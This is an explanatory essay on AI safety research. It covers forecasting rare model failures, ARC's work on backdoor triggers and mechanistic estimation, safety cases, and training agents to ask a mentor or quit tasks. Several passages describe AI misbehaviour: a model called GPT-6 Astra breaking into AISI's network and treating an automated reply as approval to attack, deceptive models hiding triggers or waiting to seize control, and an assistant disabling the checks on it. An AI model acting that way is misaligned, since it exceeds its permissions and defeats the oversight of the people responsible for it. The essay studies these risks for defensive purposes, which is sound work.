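Suppose the office assistant's developers test it on 1,000 emails from would-be fraudsters, and it pays none of them. The developers then calculate how likely it was to pay each one. The probability is at least 10⁻⁸ for one email in 100 and at least 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, when the number of emails grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 emails and about 3.4 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 emails would then have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting paid, and the riskiest of 10 million would have about a 1 in 80 chance.

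Small errors in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the probability for the one-in-1,000 email were 10⁻⁶·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 emails would fall by a factor of eight, to about 1 in 20,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the new method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

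Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The model's likelihood of choosing the bad option varied with its background instructions, and the forecasts for the worst instructions were off by about 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no tested instructions had made the bad option more likely than not. A model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

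This method could help with the rare failures that small tests miss, but it can't find a trigger that makes the model behave differently from how it behaved in every test. Suppose the assistant has a 10⁻¹² chance of paying in response to each ordinary fraudulent email, but always pays if the email contains the factors of RSA-2048. The tested emails all give the same probability, so the curve is flat and the forecast stays near 10⁻¹² however many emails the assistant will receive. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they warn that a test may be too small to show the extreme cases.

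### What the theory of backdoors requires

Such monitoring has to assume that the trigger is random, as shown by ARC's game between an attacker and a defender who checks each input as it arrives. ARC explains that without this requirement, the attacker could take two models that agree on almost everything and choose an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender could then only guess, because nothing would show which model was the original.

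The defender's best method works only if the two models disagree rarely enough for networks of their size. ARC considers this a reasonable assumption for deceptive models, because developers tend to use more training data for larger networks. A network with a billion parameters might train on a billion examples. If it misbehaved on one input in 10 million, it would do so about 100 times during training, so training would probably remove the behavior. Only much rarer misbehavior is likely to survive, and the defender's method works on misbehavior that rare.

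The defender wins by training new models that are more normal than the suspect one. ARC doubts that other ways of favoring normal models would help against deception, because deceptive planning may be the more general strategy, and those methods would then favor it.

The attack that beats a defender with realistic computing power depends on a secret key that would reveal the altered model. Jacob Hilton of ARC therefore suggests that developers examine the training data and monitor the model during training to catch the hidden behavior when it appears. ARC proposes a variant of the game that would give the defender a full record of the attacker's computation, but has not shown that the defender would win.

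### Estimates that don't run the model

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center narrowed its research goal to learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling does, as *Competing with sampling* explains. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the underlying conjecture that if sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

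The Alignment Research Center published its strongest result so far in May 2026, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP is a simple kind of neural network, and the ones in the paper were untrained, with random weights. The paper estimates a network's average output directly from its weights, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the method were more accurate, over a wide range of computing budgets, than sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. In some cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they often took longer to run because they were not optimized for real hardware.

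The advantage was even greater for rare events. N ordinary samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with less than 30% error.

Developers could in principle train a network to reduce the calculated probability of a disaster. A rare disaster might never occur during ordinary training, but a calculation might still show how it could happen. The researchers used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This showed that such training is possible, though the resulting network did no better than one trained the usual way.

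None of this works yet on a trained language model. The calculation assumes that internal activity roughly follows bell curves, then adds the simplest corrections, which miss the more complicated patterns that training creates. The researchers hope to keep a record of the important patterns and update it at each training step, but they expect this to be much harder than the case they have solved.

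### What developers count as evidence

Since nobody can yet calculate these risks for a leading model, developers have to argue for its safety from other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

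The first two arguments don't depend on finding the failing input. If the bank refuses all large payments, the assistant can't send one, no matter what input would trigger it to try. But an argument that a model lacks some ability can fail for the next model, as it would have when GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network.

For the third argument, Anthropic's 2026 assessments use test results, readings of models' internal computation, and searches of past transcripts. The company also plans to use monitoring after release.

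Monitoring after release covers real inputs, including any that testers couldn't produce. But it can only detect a failure that has already begun, so developers still need a safeguard that can stop the failure in time.

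## Training systems to hold back in unfamiliar situations

Developers don't need to foresee every situation if one response is acceptable in all the situations they miss. They could train the office assistant to stop and ask the company's accountant whenever a case is too different from those it has seen. The assistant would have to learn to recognize unfamiliar cases, but not how to handle each one. Inaction counts as acceptable behavior in Hubinger's sense, so an assistant that asks too often would usually be annoying but not dangerous.

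The "saferous" puzzle gives one reason to train systems to hold back. If the training examples fit both a safe rule and a dangerous one, a learner that considers both can detect when they disagree about a new case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points to proposals by Cohen and Hutter and by Ebtekar and Cohen that rely on uncertainty about which rule is right, which even an ideal learner cannot eliminate. The proposals aim to stop very capable agents from taking dangerous new actions on their own.

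### Practicing on likely catastrophes

*Online Learning 2* describes researcher Jessica Taylor's idea for an early mathematical model that builds on Christiano's "learning with catastrophes." The model uses a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. The options are candidate policies, such as different versions of the office assistant. During a practice phase, the learner may pick catastrophic policies because the catastrophes are simulated or people only review the proposed actions. It must then choose one policy for real use.

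A policy's payoff on a case is R − C/τ, where R is its reward (between 0 and 1), C is its chance of causing a catastrophe, and τ is a small number called the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe cancels the reward for handling a case perfectly. But payoffs can then fall to minus a million, and standard methods need an enormous number of practice cases when payoffs vary that much.

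Taylor's solution is to have the learner practice on cases that seem likely to cause a catastrophe, and to cap the penalty. The developers' guess about where catastrophes happen needs only "a grain of truth". Suppose one version of the assistant is dangerous only when it receives forged notices of new bank details, which make up one invoice in a million. If the developers make such notices 1% of the practice cases, the learner will meet one about every 100 cases instead of every million. The amount of practice needed then depends on how good the guess is and no longer on τ.

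The guess must contain a grain of truth for every candidate policy, which *Online Learning 2* says may be very difficult. The method also fails if a system can escape the simulation, because its practice catastrophes would then be real. A later version of the model drops the separate practice phase and lets the learner decide at each step whether to check for a catastrophe, but it still needs estimates of how often to check.

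### Asking instead of trying

A learner that can ask for advice can learn about catastrophes without causing them, even in simulation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that handles T situations in a row. In each one, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The paper defines a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair.

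The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened already. The product of these payoffs is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Small risks add up over many steps. An assistant with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each invoice has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them.

Plaut and colleagues compare this product with the mentor's. The difference, called regret, is the extra risk of catastrophe from using the agent instead of the mentor. As T grows, they want regret to approach zero and the agent to ask about a shrinking share of cases. The agent never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

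To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to similar cases. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there. The assumption, called local generalization, is that for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The right side is a constant L times the distance between the situations. If the accountant approved a $4,000 payment to a supplier, approving a $4,010 payment on the same terms should be almost as safe. The distance can use any numerical description of the situation for which the assumption holds, not just money or physical position.

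This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions while handling a million cases. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, each wrong choice has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million cases is about one in 77,000.

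### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master when mistakes are harmless. A class qualifies if the learner's total number of mistakes is limited, like the limit of 19 for the assistant that follows a majority vote of rules. Other classes qualify if the cases are not too concentrated on particular inputs.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. For each case it does the following:

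1. It picks a candidate policy at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights, and finds the action that this policy recommends.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

It also asks about a few cases at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor.

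The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. Any action the agent takes without asking is one the mentor chose in a similar case, so by local generalization it is at most slightly more dangerous than the mentor's own choice. The agent compares new cases only with cases the mentor decided, not with its own past actions. So if the assistant's payments grow a little each month, it can't use last month's unreviewed payment to justify a larger one.

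If n numbers describe a situation and T is the number of cases, the bound on the extra risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. The number of questions the system asks grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1, the system asks about 10% of a million cases but only 1% of a trillion, and the bound on the extra risk is one-fiftieth as large at a trillion cases as at a million.

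The results are much weaker for more complicated situations. With n = 10, by the same formula, the system would ask about 72% of a million cases and 52% of a trillion. The bound on the extra risk is slightly higher at a trillion cases than at a million, though it eventually approaches zero. Describing an email and its context would probably take far more than ten numbers.

Developers choose T in advance, and a larger T makes the similarity check stricter from the start, so the falling bound also does not mean that a given agent gets safer the longer it runs.

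Because an agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also require the agent to do its job well. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading permanently to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell". An agent cannot guarantee a good choice by experimenting, but it can ask a mentor. They prove that under similar assumptions the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, even if some actions are irreversible.

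They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it requires a perfect measure of how much situations differ and part of the calculation takes a lot of computing power. Giving the agent examples before it starts could greatly reduce how many questions it needs to ask, since it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

### Language models that may quit

A simpler version of this idea needs no new training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told language models that they could quit a task. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving bank accounts, medical records, door locks and similar tools. Every request was harmless but left out something important. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

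One task asked the agent to move a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With ordinary instructions, the agent assumed the first was correct and sent the money. When the instructions merely allowed it to quit, it recognized the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. It stopped and asked only when the instructions required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

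Across all the models, permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The stricter instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but the results varied widely:

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
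| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because its helpfulness was already low. Bonagiri and colleagues think the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness, a drop hidden by the average. Every task contained a gap or a risk, so the experiment doesn't measure how often these instructions would make a model quit an ordinary task it could have finished safely.

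The models also only had to recognize that a request was ambiguous, which may be easier than recognizing that a whole situation is unlike anything in training.

### Whether trained caution lasts and spreads

Caution that comes from instructions can disappear when someone changes the instructions, so developers would prefer to train it in. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the effects of such training can last. The researchers trained agents to be safe in simulated tasks with tools, then trained them to be more helpful. The agents kept 84% of the safety gains.

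However, an agent that stays cautious on familiar kinds of tasks may not be cautious on new ones. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter, and another, based on a language model, handled customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

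Their explanation is that doing a task safely depends on its details in a more complicated way than simply doing it does. An assistant that can pay one supplier can probably pay another, but the warning signs of fraud may differ between a plumber and a law firm. If so, better training methods alone may not close the gap. A general habit of asking might carry over to new tasks better than separate precautions for each one, but these experiments did not test that.

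### Recognizing an unfamiliar case

Agents can miss a change that a person would notice immediately. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right of the level, so agents often learn to run right and ignore the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent should ask for help.

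Asking for help consistently improved the agents' results. But methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues found signs that this state did not represent the coin at all, so moving the coin would not have made the level look unfamiliar. Asking after the first mistake is good enough in a game, but not when that mistake is an irreversible payment.

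A dangerous case can also look familiar. If a fraudster copies a real supplier's letter perfectly and changes only the account number, the assistant may treat the request as ordinary. Making the detector more sensitive would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector flags 99% of dangerous invoices and 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million invoices, it flags 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the alarms are false, so an accountant who reviews them may start approving everything.

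The person who answers must also know what is safe, because the mathematical guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. An accountant can easily reject a proposal to break into the bank, but may be unable to judge a thousand lines of new payment software. The agent must then wait for that person to answer. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to attack and then sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

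### When stopping is dangerous

Doing nothing is safe for a chatbot, but not for a car in the fast lane of a highway. Even the office assistant could cause serious harm by stopping at the wrong moment. If it holds a payment to the company's insurer past the deadline, the company could lose its coverage. Someone who knows that strange invoices make the assistant stop could also send hundreds of them to shut down the company's payments.

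Robotics engineers therefore prepare a fallback action instead of just switching the machine off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several such designs. In one, a program predicts which states the robot could reach in the next few moments and passes control to a separate safety controller if any of them is dangerous. Another, called FORTRESS, uses AI models to generate fallback plans while the robot is running and accepts those that avoid known failures.

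A fallback chosen this way could still lead to a failure nobody has seen before. The office assistant's developers have an easier task, because they can arrange the work so that stopping does little harm. For example, they could have the assistant prepare payments a week before they are due, so that the accountant has time to answer.

### Which missing situations caution covers

Holding back helps most when a system discovers an option that its training examples never included. Suppose an honest but imperfectly trained assistant finds that it can alter the program that scores its accounts. If it has learned to ask before taking a new kind of action, it doesn't need to have learned that this one is wrong. The developers can refuse and add the case to the next version's training.

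Training a system to hold back can also help with rare cases if they look unusual. Kokotajlo describes an honest system whose goals could change after its copies debate for a long time. The training might help there too, if the system treats a radical new conclusion as a reason to consult people before acting.

Training a system to be cautious helps much less if the system is deliberately waiting for a chance to seize control. It can ask about every strange invoice in testing, then act without asking when it finds a real opportunity. The guarantee that Plaut and colleagues proved doesn't cover this case, because their algorithm always asks when the similarity check fails, whereas a trained network asks only if training gave it that habit and nothing overrides it.

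Training for caution could still be worthwhile if it takes hold before a model develops goals it would hide. Developers can also put the similarity check in a separate program that holds unusual payments until the accountant approves them. This works even if the assistant is unwilling to ask, but only as long as the assistant cannot disable the program or disguise a theft as an ordinary payment.
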